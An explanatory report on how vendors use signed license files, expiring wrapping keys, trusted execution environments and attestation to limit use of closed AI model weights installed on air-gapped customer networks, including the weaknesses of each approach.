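# Time-limited keys and offline license renewal for AI models on disconnected networks

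## Closed models on disconnected machines, and what an expiry date can do

A time-limited key is a cryptographic key that a machine should stop using after a set date, or after a set amount of work, unless its issuer sends a new one. Some AI vendors deliver models to customers whose computers have no connection to outside networks, and time-limited keys are one way to keep some control over those copies. The vendor encrypts the model, installs it at the customer's site and issues a key or signed license file that is valid for, say, a year. The model should stop running at the end of the year unless someone has brought in a replacement by hand.

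### What the vendor hands over

The valuable part of an AI model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training. RAND, an American research organization, says they encode the model's core capabilities. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, stored in ordinary files. The software that runs them is mostly generic and free to download, so anyone with the weights in readable form and enough computing power can run the model. They can also retrain it, remove its safety training or pass it on.

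Anyone can download those files for an open-weight model, but the vendor of a closed model keeps them secret. Most customers never receive them and instead send prompts to a data center that the vendor controls and get text back. Because the vendor hosts the model, it can close an account in an afternoon, replace a faulty version for every user overnight, and search its logs for misuse. It can also withdraw the model altogether by taking it off its own servers.

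Some customers cannot use a model this way because their data may not leave the building. In *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, Shirodkar (2025) listed the usual reasons as regulation, national sovereignty, latency and volume of data, and added that these customers had previously been limited to open-source models. Microsoft, which sells language and speech software in "disconnected containers", accepts applicants that have no internet connection, connect only occasionally, or are under strict rules against sending any data back to the cloud. The reseller Cirrascale aims its offer of Google's Gemini models at defense, finance, healthcare and higher education, though that comes from a marketing page, which is weak evidence of who actually buys.

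The strictest of these customers keep an air gap, which means that no network link connects their system to the outside and data crosses only on physical media or by hand. Closed models already run in such places. Google sells Gemini on a product that Sambi (2026) describes as fully disconnected in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*. According to Shirodkar, the US government had authorized that product for Secret and Top Secret missions by April 2025. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists several Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecom company KDDI among the early adopters of Gemini on customers' premises, a release that included the air-gapped version. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network.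 An OpenAI representative had brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards, according to Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

"On-premises" is a looser term than "air-gapped", though vendors' announcements make the two easy to confuse. In December 2026 Anthropic's Claude models became available inside customers' own data centers for the first time, through a service called AWS AI Factories. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, installs and operates the machines, while the customer supplies space and power, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are coming by the same route. The installation stays connected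 to the AWS services the customer already uses, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, found no description from AWS or Anthropic of running it without a network. Cornelißen compares the arrangement to a cage that the customer has moved into its own house while AWS and Anthropic keep the key. The vendor hardly needs an expiry date, because it keeps most of the powers of a hosting company.

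The vendor loses those powers when the model runs behind an air gap. It has no account to close. Microsoft's disconnected containers write their usage records to a disk at the customer's site, so the vendor sees them only if the customer hands them over. A corrected version takes effect when the customer fetches and installs it. The contract still binds the customer, but Pogorelec (2026) writes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that once weights leave the vendor's data center, the vendor has no technical way to enforce it. An expiry date is an attempt to restore a little of that enforcement.

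### The tools

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. Encrypting the weights W with a key K produces a file C that looks like random bytes, and decrypting C with K gives back W. In AES-256, a very common method, the key is a string of 256 bits, so there are 2^256 possible keys (roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros), too many for anyone to try. The key that decrypts the weights themselves is called the data key. Because it is only 32 bytes, the vendor can guard it instead of hundreds of gigabytes of weights, but a thief could also copy it easily, even onto a slip of paper.

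A vendor creates a digital signature for a file with a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone changes even one character of the file, the check fails, and they cannot use the public key to make a new signature. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) says a signature "ties the identity of the author to the contents". So a vendor can write "this machine, until 31 December 2027" into a file, and the customer cannot edit the date without invalidating the signature. But this only works if the program checks the signature. If someone removes the check, the program will run with any date in the file, or with no file.

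Encryption at rest protects stored data, so a stolen disk is unreadable if the machine was off and the key is somewhere else. But the weights have to be decrypted when the model runs, because the chips multiply the actual numbers. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for scrambling where weights sit in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), describes how common software stores them in large unbroken blocks. The blocks stay in place as long as the model is serving, and the GPU reads them repeatedly in a predictable order. This layout makes the model fast, but it also leaves a complete readable copy in one place for anyone who can access that memory.

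Encryption in use is meant to deal with this. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the machine's own operator should be unable to read or alter. The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory and decrypts it when it returns, using keys that never leave the chip. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026) describes IBM's version, in which neither the system administrators nor the hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines, can reach those keys. Companies mostly bought TEEs to protect their data from a cloud provider. Here, the TEE must instead keep out the customer, who has the administrator's password and can open the machine's case.

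A vendor also needs some evidence that the TEE on the far side is real. Attestation supplies it: the hardware signs a statement about which hardware and software are running, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. Pogorelec walks through one scheme, the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the confidential computing company OPAQUE:

1. The protected program asks a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key, for a challenge that is valid only once.
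2. The processor, and where required the GPU, signs a statement that ties together the challenge, a fingerprint of the running software, and a fresh key for receiving the answer.
3. The broker checks the signatures, checks that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them, and checks that the statement is new.
4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the weights' key so that only that program can open it. If anything differs, it sends nothing.

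The single-use challenge stops an operator from recording a good answer and replaying it later. It also requires messages to travel in both directions, so somebody must carry them across the air gap, or the broker must run inside it, on the customer's premises. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware. The public demonstration uses made-up evidence in an ordinary program, and its 91 automatic checks test the protocol's logic but not the chips. The technology in general is still young. More than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked priorities for the field in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). They placed running AI inside TEEs fourth in importance and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, which suggests that both still need work.

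### A key does not age

None of these tools contains a notion of time. Decryption is a function of two inputs:

W = Decrypt(K, C)

Decryption takes only K and C as inputs, not the date, so the same K and C will still produce the same W in ten years. The key keeps working after the license ends, just as the combination to an office safe still opens it after the lease on the office runs out.

Cryptographers who study "key leasing", the problem of lending somebody a key and reliably getting it back, start from this fact. *Public Key Encryption with Secure Key Leasing* (2023) gives the example of an employee who leaves an organization and can keep and use a copy of an ordinary key. In *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* (2025), Kitagawa, Liu and colleagues call the goal "classically impossible" for both keys and software, since the borrower can always make a copy.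 *A Simple Framework for Secure Key Leasing* (2024) treats changing the key as the standard remedy in practice. This protects whatever the owner encrypts afterwards, but anyone who kept last year's encrypted weights and the old key can still read those weights.

Quantum keys offer one way around the limits of classical ones, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Kitagawa and colleagues build keys out of such states. To return a key, the borrower measures it in a way that destroys the information needed for decryption, and sends the result as proof. The scheme guarantees that a borrower whose proof passes has only a negligible chance of still being able to do what the key allowed. In their version the lender needs only an ordinary computer, but the borrower has to store and operate on quantum states, which a rack of GPUs cannot do. Returning the key also would not take back weights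 that the borrower had already decrypted and saved, because those are ordinary data that can be copied.

So on any machine that a vendor can actually ship to today, expiry is something that a component of the machine does. Some piece of software or hardware reads a clock or a counter, compares it with a limit, and acts:

```
if now < end_date:   use K to decrypt the weights
otherwise:           refuse, or erase K
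```

Erasing the key at expiry is stronger than refusing to use it. A component that only refuses still has the key, so an operator who sets the clock back may be able to use the model again. Erasing removes the key from that machine, but any copy made earlier, such as one in a backup, still works.

With a hosted model, this comparison runs on the vendor's computer against the vendor's clock, and the customer cannot touch either. On a disconnected machine, the customer has physical access to the clock, the component and the key. The operator can try to feed the component a false time, patch it so that the check always passes, or bypass it and take the key. An expiry date is therefore only as reliable as that component, which runs on a machine the customer owns, or at least houses.

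### Four jobs for an expiry date

How much trust is enough depends on who the vendor is dealing with. Vendors might want an expiry date in at least four different situations, which call for different protections.

The mildest case is a customer who stops paying. This is a known organization with a contract and an address, and it usually wants to go on doing business. Its staff control the machine completely, but bypassing the license would mean risking a lawsuit to save a fee. Some might set back a clock, but fewer would take a processor apart. The vendor needs a check that an ordinary administrator cannot quietly get around, and perhaps a trace of any attempt.

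A thief who takes a machine while it is switched off has no contract to lose and can work on it for as long as he likes. The model isn't running and the weights on the disk are encrypted, so whether he can use it depends largely on where the data key is kept when the power is off. If someone has to supply the key at each start, the thief can't decrypt the weights, and the expiry date hardly matters. If the machine unlocks itself when switched on, he has a working model for the rest of the license term, and perhaps for longer if he can control the clock.

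Sometimes a vendor wants to withdraw the model itself, even from an honest operator, because the model has turned out to have a dangerous flaw or a government has banned its export. If the operator cooperates, the vendor can ask for the files to be deleted, and no cryptography is needed. The expiry date is for customers who disagree or can't be reached. The vendor can then only decline the next renewal and wait for the current license to expire. With a term of length T, the wait can be as long as T, and it averages T/2 if the decision falls at a random moment, or about six months for a one-year license. Cornelißen considers the same event from the customer's side, where a change of terms, a discontinued model or an export ban affects the customer's work without the customer having a say.

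The hardest opponent to stop is an operator who sets out to copy the weights, whether a single employee or the whole organization. This operator has the machine, the passwords and a valid license, so the model is running and its key is in use. A single successful copy is enough, because it can run elsewhere on software that doesn't check for a license. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out that trusted hardware secures the environment in which a model runs, not the model file, so someone can still take a working copy. One answer is device binding, which ties the license or key to one machine through an identity that is hard to copy. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using TEEs and similar security hardware for this, so that nobody can transfer licensed weights to another device. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes the approach as allowing the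 files to be copied but making them useless without authorized hardware. This works as long as the key stays inside the hardware. Pogorelec notes that physical attacks on such chips are real and documented, and that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an authorized key or from one that an attacker has already extracted. A shorter license term gives this operator less time to attack a live key, but it doesn't affect a copy that already exists.

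## Signed license files and how a machine checks them

An expiry date has to reach the disconnected machine somehow, and the usual carrier is a license file, a short signed text that the program reads before it runs the model. Here is an invented one for a hospital with a single server:

```
{
  "customer":    "Northfield Hospital",
  "model":       "example-model",
  "version":     "3.2",
  "device":      "7f3a-90c2-c91e",
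  "issued":      "2026-12-10",
  "valid_from":  "2027-01-01",
  "valid_until": "2027-12-31",
  "max_tokens":  5000000000,
  "serial":      4,
  "signature":   "mQ8xV1...Zt4="
}
```

Most of the fields narrow the permission. The customer's name links the file to a contract. The model and version fields stop a license for a cheap model from unlocking an expensive one, and the device field stops one license from serving several machines. The start date lets the vendor send next year's license early. The usage limit is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The serial number goes up by one with each new license, so the machine can tell an old file from its replacement. The signature covers every line above it.

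Real files look similar. Speechmatics, which sells speech recognition, includes a sample in *Licensing* that contains a customer name, a contract number, a unique ID, a start date in October 2022, an end date in October 2024 and a signed token. Three short codes allow the customer to transcribe live speech, transcribe in batches, and use any language. The quantity and unit fields are blank, and none of the readable fields identifies a machine.

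A license file can expire before the contract ends. Keygen's *Offline licensing*, a guide for software makers who use its licensing tools, suggests starting with files that last 30 days, even when the license runs longer. Each new file records the customer's current status, so a suspension takes effect once the old file expires. On an air-gapped site, though, somebody has to carry in a new file every month.

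### The check, step by step

The vendor signs the body of the file, m, with its private key. The program checks the result with the public key that the vendor built into it:

s = Sign(private key, m)

Verify(public key, m, s) = valid or invalid

If the customer changes 2027 to 2037, the result is "invalid". A full check goes in this order:

1. **Verify the signature.** If this fails, the program should ignore everything else in the file, because anyone could have written it. Keygen also tells developers to confirm beforehand that the file lists the signature method they expect. Otherwise, whoever edits the file can choose how the program checks it.
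2. **Match the device.** The program works out the identity of the machine it is running on and compares it with the one in the file.
3. **Compare the date.** The current time must fall between the start and end dates. Keygen adds a test for an issue date that lies in the future, which suggests that somebody has set the clock back. This catches only the crudest false dates.
4. **Check the serial number.** The program refuses a number lower than the highest it has already accepted, which means it needs somewhere safe to remember that number.
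5. **Allow or refuse.** If everything passes, the program loads the weights.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses licenses that AI chips would enforce themselves. In these licenses, the signature prevents counterfeiting, the serial number prevents an operator from reusing an old license on the same chip, and the device ID prevents the use of one license on many chips.

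Device matching can also hurt honest customers. PickNik's *Running Offline Without an Internet Connection* covers MoveIt Pro, a robotics program whose offline licenses last about six months by default. The program identifies a computer by a key in its TPM, a small security chip, or, if that isn't available, by the permanent address of its network card. PickNik changed how the program calculates this identity in version 9.4.2, so existing offline licenses did not work with it. Machines that could reach the license server reactivated automatically, but owners of offline machines had to request new files.

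AppsCode avoids some of this trouble by tying a license to a whole cluster of machines, using an identifier that the cluster-management software Kubernetes assigns. The customer can then replace a broken server without asking for a new license. But the identifier is only a stored number, so it is easier to copy than a key inside a security chip.

### Forging a license and removing the check

These steps produce a single yes or no. The signature protects the license file but not the program that checks it. *VirtSC* (2019), a paper on protecting software from tampering, uses license validation as an example. Users control the machine, so they can alter the program to skip the validation. The built-in public key is also vulnerable to tampering, which is why *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests storing it in tamper-resistant memory on the chip.

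How much someone gains by removing the check depends on what the license does. Some licenses only grant permission to load weights that are already on the disk in readable form. The program checks the license first but doesn't need it to load the files, so anyone who removes the check gets the whole model.

Other licenses carry a key or unlock one. The weights are then encrypted, and a program without the check still cannot run them unless it has the key. Keygen uses a small version of this idea to protect the license file itself. For a file tied to one machine, it calculates the encryption key as

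file key = SHA-256(license key + device fingerprint)

where SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. On a different machine the fingerprint is different, so the calculation gives the wrong key and the license file does not open. The program doesn't need a separate device comparison, so there is no comparison for anyone to remove. Someone who knows both inputs can still calculate the key anywhere.

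But this encrypts only the license. To protect a model the same way, the vendor has to include in the license something the model needs, such as the data key, which is usually encrypted under a second key.

Even then, only the date comparison prevents further use after the license expires. An unlocking license is therefore good at keeping out people who never had one, but much weaker against a customer whose license has expired.

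### Microsoft's disconnected containers

Microsoft sells an AI product, called disconnected containers, that works roughly like this. A container is a package with a program and the files it needs. Microsoft's containers hold models that transcribe and generate speech, translate text, analyze language, read text in images and extract data from documents. None of these are frontier language models. Microsoft says they all run on ordinary processors, and its *Containers in disconnected (offline) environments* lists a minimum of 8 processor cores and 10 GB of memory for the container that reads text from documents.

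A customer has to apply first, and Microsoft accepts only organizations it considers strategic customers or partners. The customer then buys a one-year plan and downloads the same container that connected customers use. To get the license file, the customer starts the container once with an internet connection. After that, the container can run offline, but the operator has to supply the license file each time the container starts.

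Besides granting permission, the license file serves as a key that decrypts certain files inside the container image, according to Microsoft. The company doesn't specify which files, so it is unclear whether they include the weights. When a new image contains updated encrypted files, an existing license may fail to start it, and Microsoft recommends fetching a new license after every update. A customer who updates the software may therefore need a new license before the old one expires. This is inconvenient on a disconnected site, but it also means that an old license doesn't automatically open every later version.

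Microsoft restricts each license file to the matching approved container. Its instructions do not mention tying the file to a particular machine, so the design seems to rely more on vetting customers than on device binding.

The file also has an expiry date, after which it can't start the container. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about the billing year it is based on. The main page describes a calendar-year commitment that the customer can end until midnight UTC on the last day of the year, but according to the FAQ, annual charges run from the day the customer created the account resource. For a customer who signs up in October, the two end dates are at least nine months apart, so the operator should check the date in the file.

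Trial licenses are much shorter. Under Microsoft's contract terms, they last one month, with up to two automatic renewals. Ghosh (2024), in *How to extend validity of disconnected container license*, asked on Microsoft's forum about a customer who was testing speech recognition for an air-gapped site. The container had begun showing a warning that its license would expire in three days. A Microsoft employee replied that trials last three months, and that the customer could buy an annual license or continue the test in a connected environment. The second option is of little use for an air-gapped site because Microsoft requires connected containers to keep reporting their usage to its cloud.

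### Cartesia's license proxy

Cartesia lets customers host its Sonic text-to-speech and Ink speech-to-text models, and it puts the license check in a separate program. Cartesia's *Provisioned Resources* lists this "license proxy" as its own container, alongside the container that receives requests and those that run the models. According to Cartesia's *Architecture*, the request server checks authorization with the proxy for every request. On a connected site, the proxy periodically contacts Cartesia's cloud. On an air-gapped site, it uses an offline license file.

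The customer downloads that file from Cartesia's portal and includes it in the installation or uploads it later to the running system. According to Cartesia's *Air-Gapped Deployments*, if there are several license files, the proxy uses the one with the latest issue date. An operator can therefore renew without stopping the service. A vendor can also use this rule to shorten a term by issuing a newer file with an earlier end date, if the customer agrees to load it.

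The proxy needs storage that survives a restart, since otherwise an uploaded renewal could disappear. It also keeps usage logs, which the customer exports and sends to Cartesia for billing. The logs contain no transcripts, and the customer can open them to verify this.

Cartesia's instructions describe the license as authorization and do not mention it decrypting the models. If that is the whole design, it is a permission-only license, and its strength depends on the customer not modifying the proxy or the request server. Microsoft's license is tied more closely to the software, because some files stay encrypted without it, but Cartesia's system checks its license more often.

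### Start-up checks, running checks and what happens at expiry

Checking a license only at start-up is simple, but a server that starts the day before its license expires may run for months afterwards. HashiCorp's *Terraform Enterprise will not start after a license expires* describes this problem in a tool for managing computer infrastructure. Under some of the tool's licenses, a running copy keeps working after the expiry date, but any new installation enforces it. An automated system that replaces servers as demand changes can trigger a new installation without anyone planning it. The customer may therefore discover that the license has expired only when a machine fails and its replacement won't start.

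Checking the license during operation, as Cartesia does, enforces the end date much more exactly. The vendor then has to decide what the program should do when that date arrives.

The bluntest choice is a hard stop. NetApp's *CVO shutdown due to BYOL to capacity license conversion failure* reproduces the log of a storage system whose two servers shut down at midnight on 23 May 2025, 31 days after the subscription expired. As the title suggests, the cause was a failed conversion from one type of license to another, so a hard stop can hit a customer who intends to pay. It is still the only behavior that lets a vendor withdraw a dangerous model.

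A grace period gives the customer time to fix such mistakes. Cartesia has one for expired licenses but doesn't say how long it is. Some licenses for HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, have an expiration date and a later termination date. HashiCorp's *License FAQ* defines the grace period as the time between them, which is one day for evaluation licenses and ten years for others. IBM, which owns HashiCorp, shows a sample license with a start date in 2021 and a termination date in 2031.

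The expiration date has an effect despite the ten-year period. HashiCorp lets the customer keep starting versions of Vault released before that date but blocks all later ones, including those with security fixes. The old system continues to work but slowly becomes less safe, which gives the customer a reason to renew without causing an outage. An AI vendor could copy this to get paid for new models, but it would not help withdraw an old one, because the customer keeps the old version.

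The program also has to store a record that a grace period has begun. Some customers of Liferay, which makes software for company websites, lost service immediately at expiry because their containers started as new installations after every restart, and the license system no longer treated them as being in a grace period. The remedy was to keep one small identity file in permanent storage.

A third possibility is read-only mode. According to Gradle's *License Management*, when a license expires for Develocity, a tool that records how software builds run, users can no longer publish new records but can still view old ones. This makes sense for a product that accumulates data, but a language model has no obvious read-only mode because its service is producing new text. The nearest equivalent would be to stop the model but keep the customer's past conversations, logs and settings accessible,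 so that people would at least not lose access to their own work.

### How much a software-only check is worth

If ordinary software does all the checking on a machine that the customer controls, the vendor relies mostly on the customer's reluctance to break a contract and the effort it takes to work out how the program functions. Vendors distribute finished programs as machine instructions, which are hard for people to read, and can make those instructions even harder to read. *VirtSC* studies programs that contain guards, small pieces of code that calculate a checksum of the program and react if somebody has changed it. But the guards also run on the machine the customer controls. The paper fairly describes such techniques as a way to "hamper" tampering.

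Decompilation, which rebuilds readable source code from a finished program, now takes less labor. Hobbyists have long done it with old video games. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reported on 15 October that the site decomp.dev was closing because AI had overrun its community. Its administrator wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years, and that recent AI models speed this up significantly. One developer used AI agents to rebuild the source code of a commercial shooter from 2009, and 83% of its functions now match the original byte for byte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*. That token count suggests the work was still expensive.

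These projects rebuilt games rather than attacking license checks, and their results should be read with some caution. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* points out that many of the recent successes finished work that volunteers had spent five or six years on. AI agents also do especially well at this task because they can automatically test each attempt against the original program. But rebuilding an entire game is a much bigger job than understanding how a program makes one decision. A vendor that relied on its license check being too tedious to figure out should assume that this protection has weakened and will probably keep weakening.

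A software check may still be enough for a hospital or a ministry that intends to honor its contract. It prevents accidental overuse, warns staff before the license expires, and means that anyone who keeps using the model after that date has to do so deliberately, which would look bad in court. It offers little protection against an operator who has decided to keep the model, and if the network is air-gapped, the vendor may never learn that anyone altered the program.

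Decompiling a program recovers its logic but not an AI model's weights, which come from training and can't be reconstructed from the code that loads them. If the weights are encrypted and the key is not in the software, even a perfect copy of the source code can't decrypt them. The vendor then has to control the key rather than hide the license check.

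## Expiring decryption keys and periodic re-keying

A vendor that relies on the key has to deliver a new one at each renewal. If that key encrypted the weights directly, every renewal would mean encrypting the whole model again. Two keys avoid this. The data key, K, encrypts the weights W once, before delivery. A wrapping key encrypts only K, and the vendor replaces it every term. With Rₙ as the wrapping key for term n:

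C = Encrypt(K, W)

Bₙ = Wrap(Rₙ, K)

C is the encrypted model, and Bₙ is a tiny file with K locked inside. Before the machine can decrypt C, it has to recover K:

K = Unwrap(Rₙ, Bₙ)

An office does much the same if it keeps the key to its safe in a small lockbox and changes the lockbox's combination every year, without having to touch the safe.

*Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft guideline from the US standards institute NIST, defines wrapping as encrypting a key and protecting its integrity. Because of the integrity check, the machine reports an error if the operator supplies last year's wrapping key for this year's file. Without the check, the machine could get 32 wrong bytes, use them as the decryption key, and turn the whole model into noise.

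### One start-up, from disk to memory

Suppose the hospital from the sample license has lost power overnight, and its server is starting again under license number 4.

1. The disk contains C and B₄. The machine has no readable copy of K or W.
2. The processor sets up the TEE and takes a fingerprint of the software that it loads there.
3. The protected program checks the license file: signature, device, date and serial number.
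4. The program obtains R₄, either from a key server or from a sealed copy inside the machine.
5. It unwraps B₄ and now has K in protected memory.
6. It reads C block by block, decrypts each block with K, and places the result in the protected memory of the GPUs.
7. It erases R₄ and K from memory and begins to answer requests.

The sixth step needs a lot of memory. The server that Google certifies for one version of its Gemini models has eight GPUs with 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total. A terabyte of weights would just fit, leaving little memory for the actual work.

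After the seventh step the model runs without either key, so withholding the next wrapping key has no effect until the machine restarts. To stop a running model on its end date, the program needs a check that repeats while the model runs, like Cartesia's, and must clear the GPU memory itself.

### Asking a server, or opening a sealed key

The fourth step determines how much control the vendor has. Like the key broker in the Weight Custody Manifest, an online key server releases the wrapping key only after attestation. It uses its own clock, can refuse to release the key at any start, and can record every request.

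Google has this kind of control over the connected version of Gemini, which runs on servers that customers buy. According to Google Cloud's *how it works*, the models run in confidential virtual machines, a form of TEE, and need a constant internet connection for attestation. If the site loses its connection to Google for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machines shut down until the connection returns. The server also sets its clock from Google, as the network settings in Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* show. Google doesn't describe there how it handles the decryption keys, but the arrangement is roughly like a 30-minute license that keeps renewing itself.

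An air-gapped machine can't get a key from an outside server. The site could run its own key server, which is convenient if it has many machines, but that server would also be a disconnected computer in the customer's building, so it would need an expiry date and a reliable clock, just as the model's server does.

The remaining option is to seal the key in advance. A security chip or TEE encrypts R₄ so that only the same chip or TEE can decrypt it, and only after the machine has started the same approved software. The vendor checks the attestation once, when it prepares the key, and somebody carries the result to the site. After that, the machine can restart without help, even at night.

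A sealed key may rely on a vendor approval that is a year old. If researchers have since found a flaw in the chip, an online server could withhold the key, but the sealed copy will still open. The date check depends on the local clock. Sealing can also lock out an honest operator, because a software update changes the fingerprint and the key won't open afterward unless the vendor has provided for the new version. A failed main board may make the key unrecoverable, so a spare server needs its own sealed key.

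### A few hundred bytes or a terabyte

To renew a model with 1 terabyte of encrypted weights under a new wrapping key, the vendor delivers R₅ and B₅. The data key is 32 bytes, or 40 once wrapped with a common method, so the delivery is only a few hundred bytes even with license details and a signature. The machine opens it in a fraction of a second without changing the encrypted weights, C.

Replacing the data key is a bigger job. A protected program has to read all of C, decrypt it with K, encrypt it with a new key K′ and write it back. If it gets through 2 gigabytes per second, the time is

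1,000 GB ÷ 2 GB per second = 500 seconds

or a little over eight minutes. Once a year, that is hardly a burden. The awkward parts are elsewhere. The machine needs another terabyte of free space, or a procedure that survives a power failure halfway through, and the program must have the old and new data keys at the same time.

The vendor could instead encrypt the model at its own premises, but then it has to deliver the whole terabyte. The download takes about two and a quarter hours over a 1-gigabit-per-second line, the minimum Google requires for connected Gemini. An air-gapped site would have to receive a disk, whereas a wrapping key can fit on a sheet of paper. A vendor with 100 customers, each with a separate data key, would need about 14 hours of machine time for every round of re-encryption. It should still give them separate keys, because a shared key leaked at one site would decrypt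 the model at all the others.

Barker and Barker observe that organizations generally keep keys for stored data longer than keys for communications, because re-encrypting the data may be burdensome. For very large or distributed databases, they call the cost of changing keys "painfully high". Model weights are easier to re-encrypt because they have a fixed size and nobody edits them between versions. A vendor could usually change the data key every year, but it is less clear whether it would gain much by doing so.

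### What a new data key cannot take back

Changing only the wrapping key leaves K unchanged. Someone who captured K from the running machine in the first year can still use it to decrypt C in the fifth, without any further renewals.

An old wrapping key is also dangerous, because R₁ decrypts B₁ to give the same K that B₅ contains, and B₁ is an ordinary file that may be in any backup. The machine therefore has to erase R₁ when the first term ends, but it should test the new key first so that a faulty renewal doesn't leave the customer unable to use the model.

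Re-encrypting the model with a new data key solves part of this problem. The old key, K, can't open the new copy, C′, but it still opens last year's backup of C. With email, a new key would at least protect future messages, which are new secrets. But if the model hasn't changed, a thief with K and an old copy of C already has everything in C′.

Re-encryption therefore helps against someone who has captured K but gets the encrypted weights only after the change. This is plausible because a 32-byte key is easier to take out of a building than a terabyte of weights. A new data key for version 4 of the model also stops anyone who kept the version 3 key from decrypting the new weights. The sensible time to replace the data key is thus during a model update, when somebody has to bring in a terabyte anyway.

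Destroying every copy of K can deal with old copies of C that nobody has yet decrypted. It makes them all useless at once, including forgotten backups, and takes much less time than overwriting the disks. However, Barker and Barker warn that simple deletion might not completely remove a key, which may need overwriting several times, and that keys kept in memory for a long time can become "burned in". One remedy they mention is to split the key into shares and update the shares frequently.

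The vendor will also want evidence that the old key has been erased. A TEE can attest that it is running a program that erases the key, and the program can return a signed receipt when it finishes. If the vendor trusts the hardware and the program, it knows that this machine has erased its copy. The receipt doesn't cover copies of K made earlier or weights that somebody has already saved in readable form.

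### Twelve wrapped keys at delivery

A vendor that wants monthly control without sending new files every month can install twelve wrapped copies of the data key at delivery, B₁ to B₁₂, each under a different wrapping key. The copies add only a few kilobytes to the encrypted weights. The vendor then releases one wrapping key each month. A 256-bit key is 64 hexadecimal characters, short enough for an administrator to type in. Cinemas use a related arrangement, in which the encrypted film and its key arrive separately.

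The vendor doesn't have to store twelve secrets for every customer. It can calculate them from a single master key M:

Rₙ = Derive(M, device, n)

The function is one-way, so a customer who has March's key can't recover M or calculate April's key. Barker and Barker suggest that a year may be an appropriate period for a master key of this kind, depending on how the organization uses it, which matches a supply of twelve monthly keys.

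If the vendor withholds August's key, nobody on the site can open B₈, even by setting the clock forward. Cryptography therefore enforces the start of each month's access but not the end. March's key still opens B₃ in August, and all twelve files contain the same K, so an operator who saved March's key and B₃ doesn't need August's key. The program has to erase the old pair and refuse it if somebody restores it from a backup.

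Giving each month its own data key wouldn't solve this. The vendor would have to install twelve encrypted copies of the model, 12 terabytes in all. Every copy would contain the same weights, so anyone who kept the March copy and its key would still have the model in August.

A better improvement is to combine the monthly key with a secret D that never leaves the machine's security chip:

Bₙ = Wrap(Derive(D, Rₙ), K)

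An outsider who intercepts the monthly key then can't use it on another computer, even with a full copy of the disk. An operator who wants to reuse March's key has to do it on the original machine, where the chip or the protected program may be able to reject it. These protections don't help if the operator extracts K from the machine, because K works without D or any monthly key.

Releasing keys monthly cuts a vendor's average wait to withdraw a model from about six months to about two weeks, provided the machine enforces the expiry at the end of each month. But the customer then depends on twelve renewals a year, and a lost message or an absent administrator can disrupt any of them.

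### How long a key should last

Cryptographers call the working life of a key its cryptoperiod. Barker and Barker define it as the time during which legitimate users are authorized to use a particular key, or during which a system's keys remain in effect. The cryptoperiod limits permission to use the key, so somebody has to stop using the key or destroy it when the period ends.

They list six things that a limited cryptoperiod restricts:

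- the amount of encrypted material that an attacker can study to find the key
- the damage if one key leaks
- the use of a particular encryption method, for example to its estimated useful life
- the time available for getting past the physical, procedural and software barriers around the key
- the period in which information is at risk after someone discloses the key by accident
- the time available for attacks that need a great deal of computation

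Some of these reasons matter much more than others for encrypted weights. The ones about studying ciphertext and heavy computation matter little with a 256-bit key and a sound encryption method. Barker and Barker base their suggested periods more on how well organizations guard their keys than on the strength of the mathematics. They prefer one year to two mainly because someone is more likely to get unauthorized access within two years.

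If the chance of a break-in is 5 percent in any year and the years are independent, the chance over two years is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent. A key that lasts one year therefore faces about half the risk of one that lasts two. But the shorter period only helps if a stolen key stops being useful once it is replaced. This is mostly true for email, although the stolen key can still decrypt old messages. If a model's weights stay fixed, a single theft of the data key at any time in the five years a customer might use the model can be enough to expose them.

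The data key's cryptoperiod is the important one for protecting the weights. A vendor that replaces the wrapping key every year can truthfully say that it changes its keys annually, even though the data key, K, stays the same for as long as the customer has that version of the model. K also appears in memory at every start, whichever wrapping key unlocked it. The annual wrapping key mainly determines when a compliant machine stops running the model.

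The draft gives separate periods for wrapping keys. An organization that wraps very large numbers of keys in a short time should change its wrapping key after about a day or a week. One that wraps only a few may use the same wrapping key for up to two years, and recipients may keep unwrapping with it for up to three years after that. A vendor that wraps one data key per customer is in the second group, so it doesn't need a term as short as a year to follow this guidance. Barker and Barker describe all their periods as rough guides, and they don't discuss licenses. A vendor that sets a one-year term will usually do so for commercial reasons or to be able to withdraw the model.

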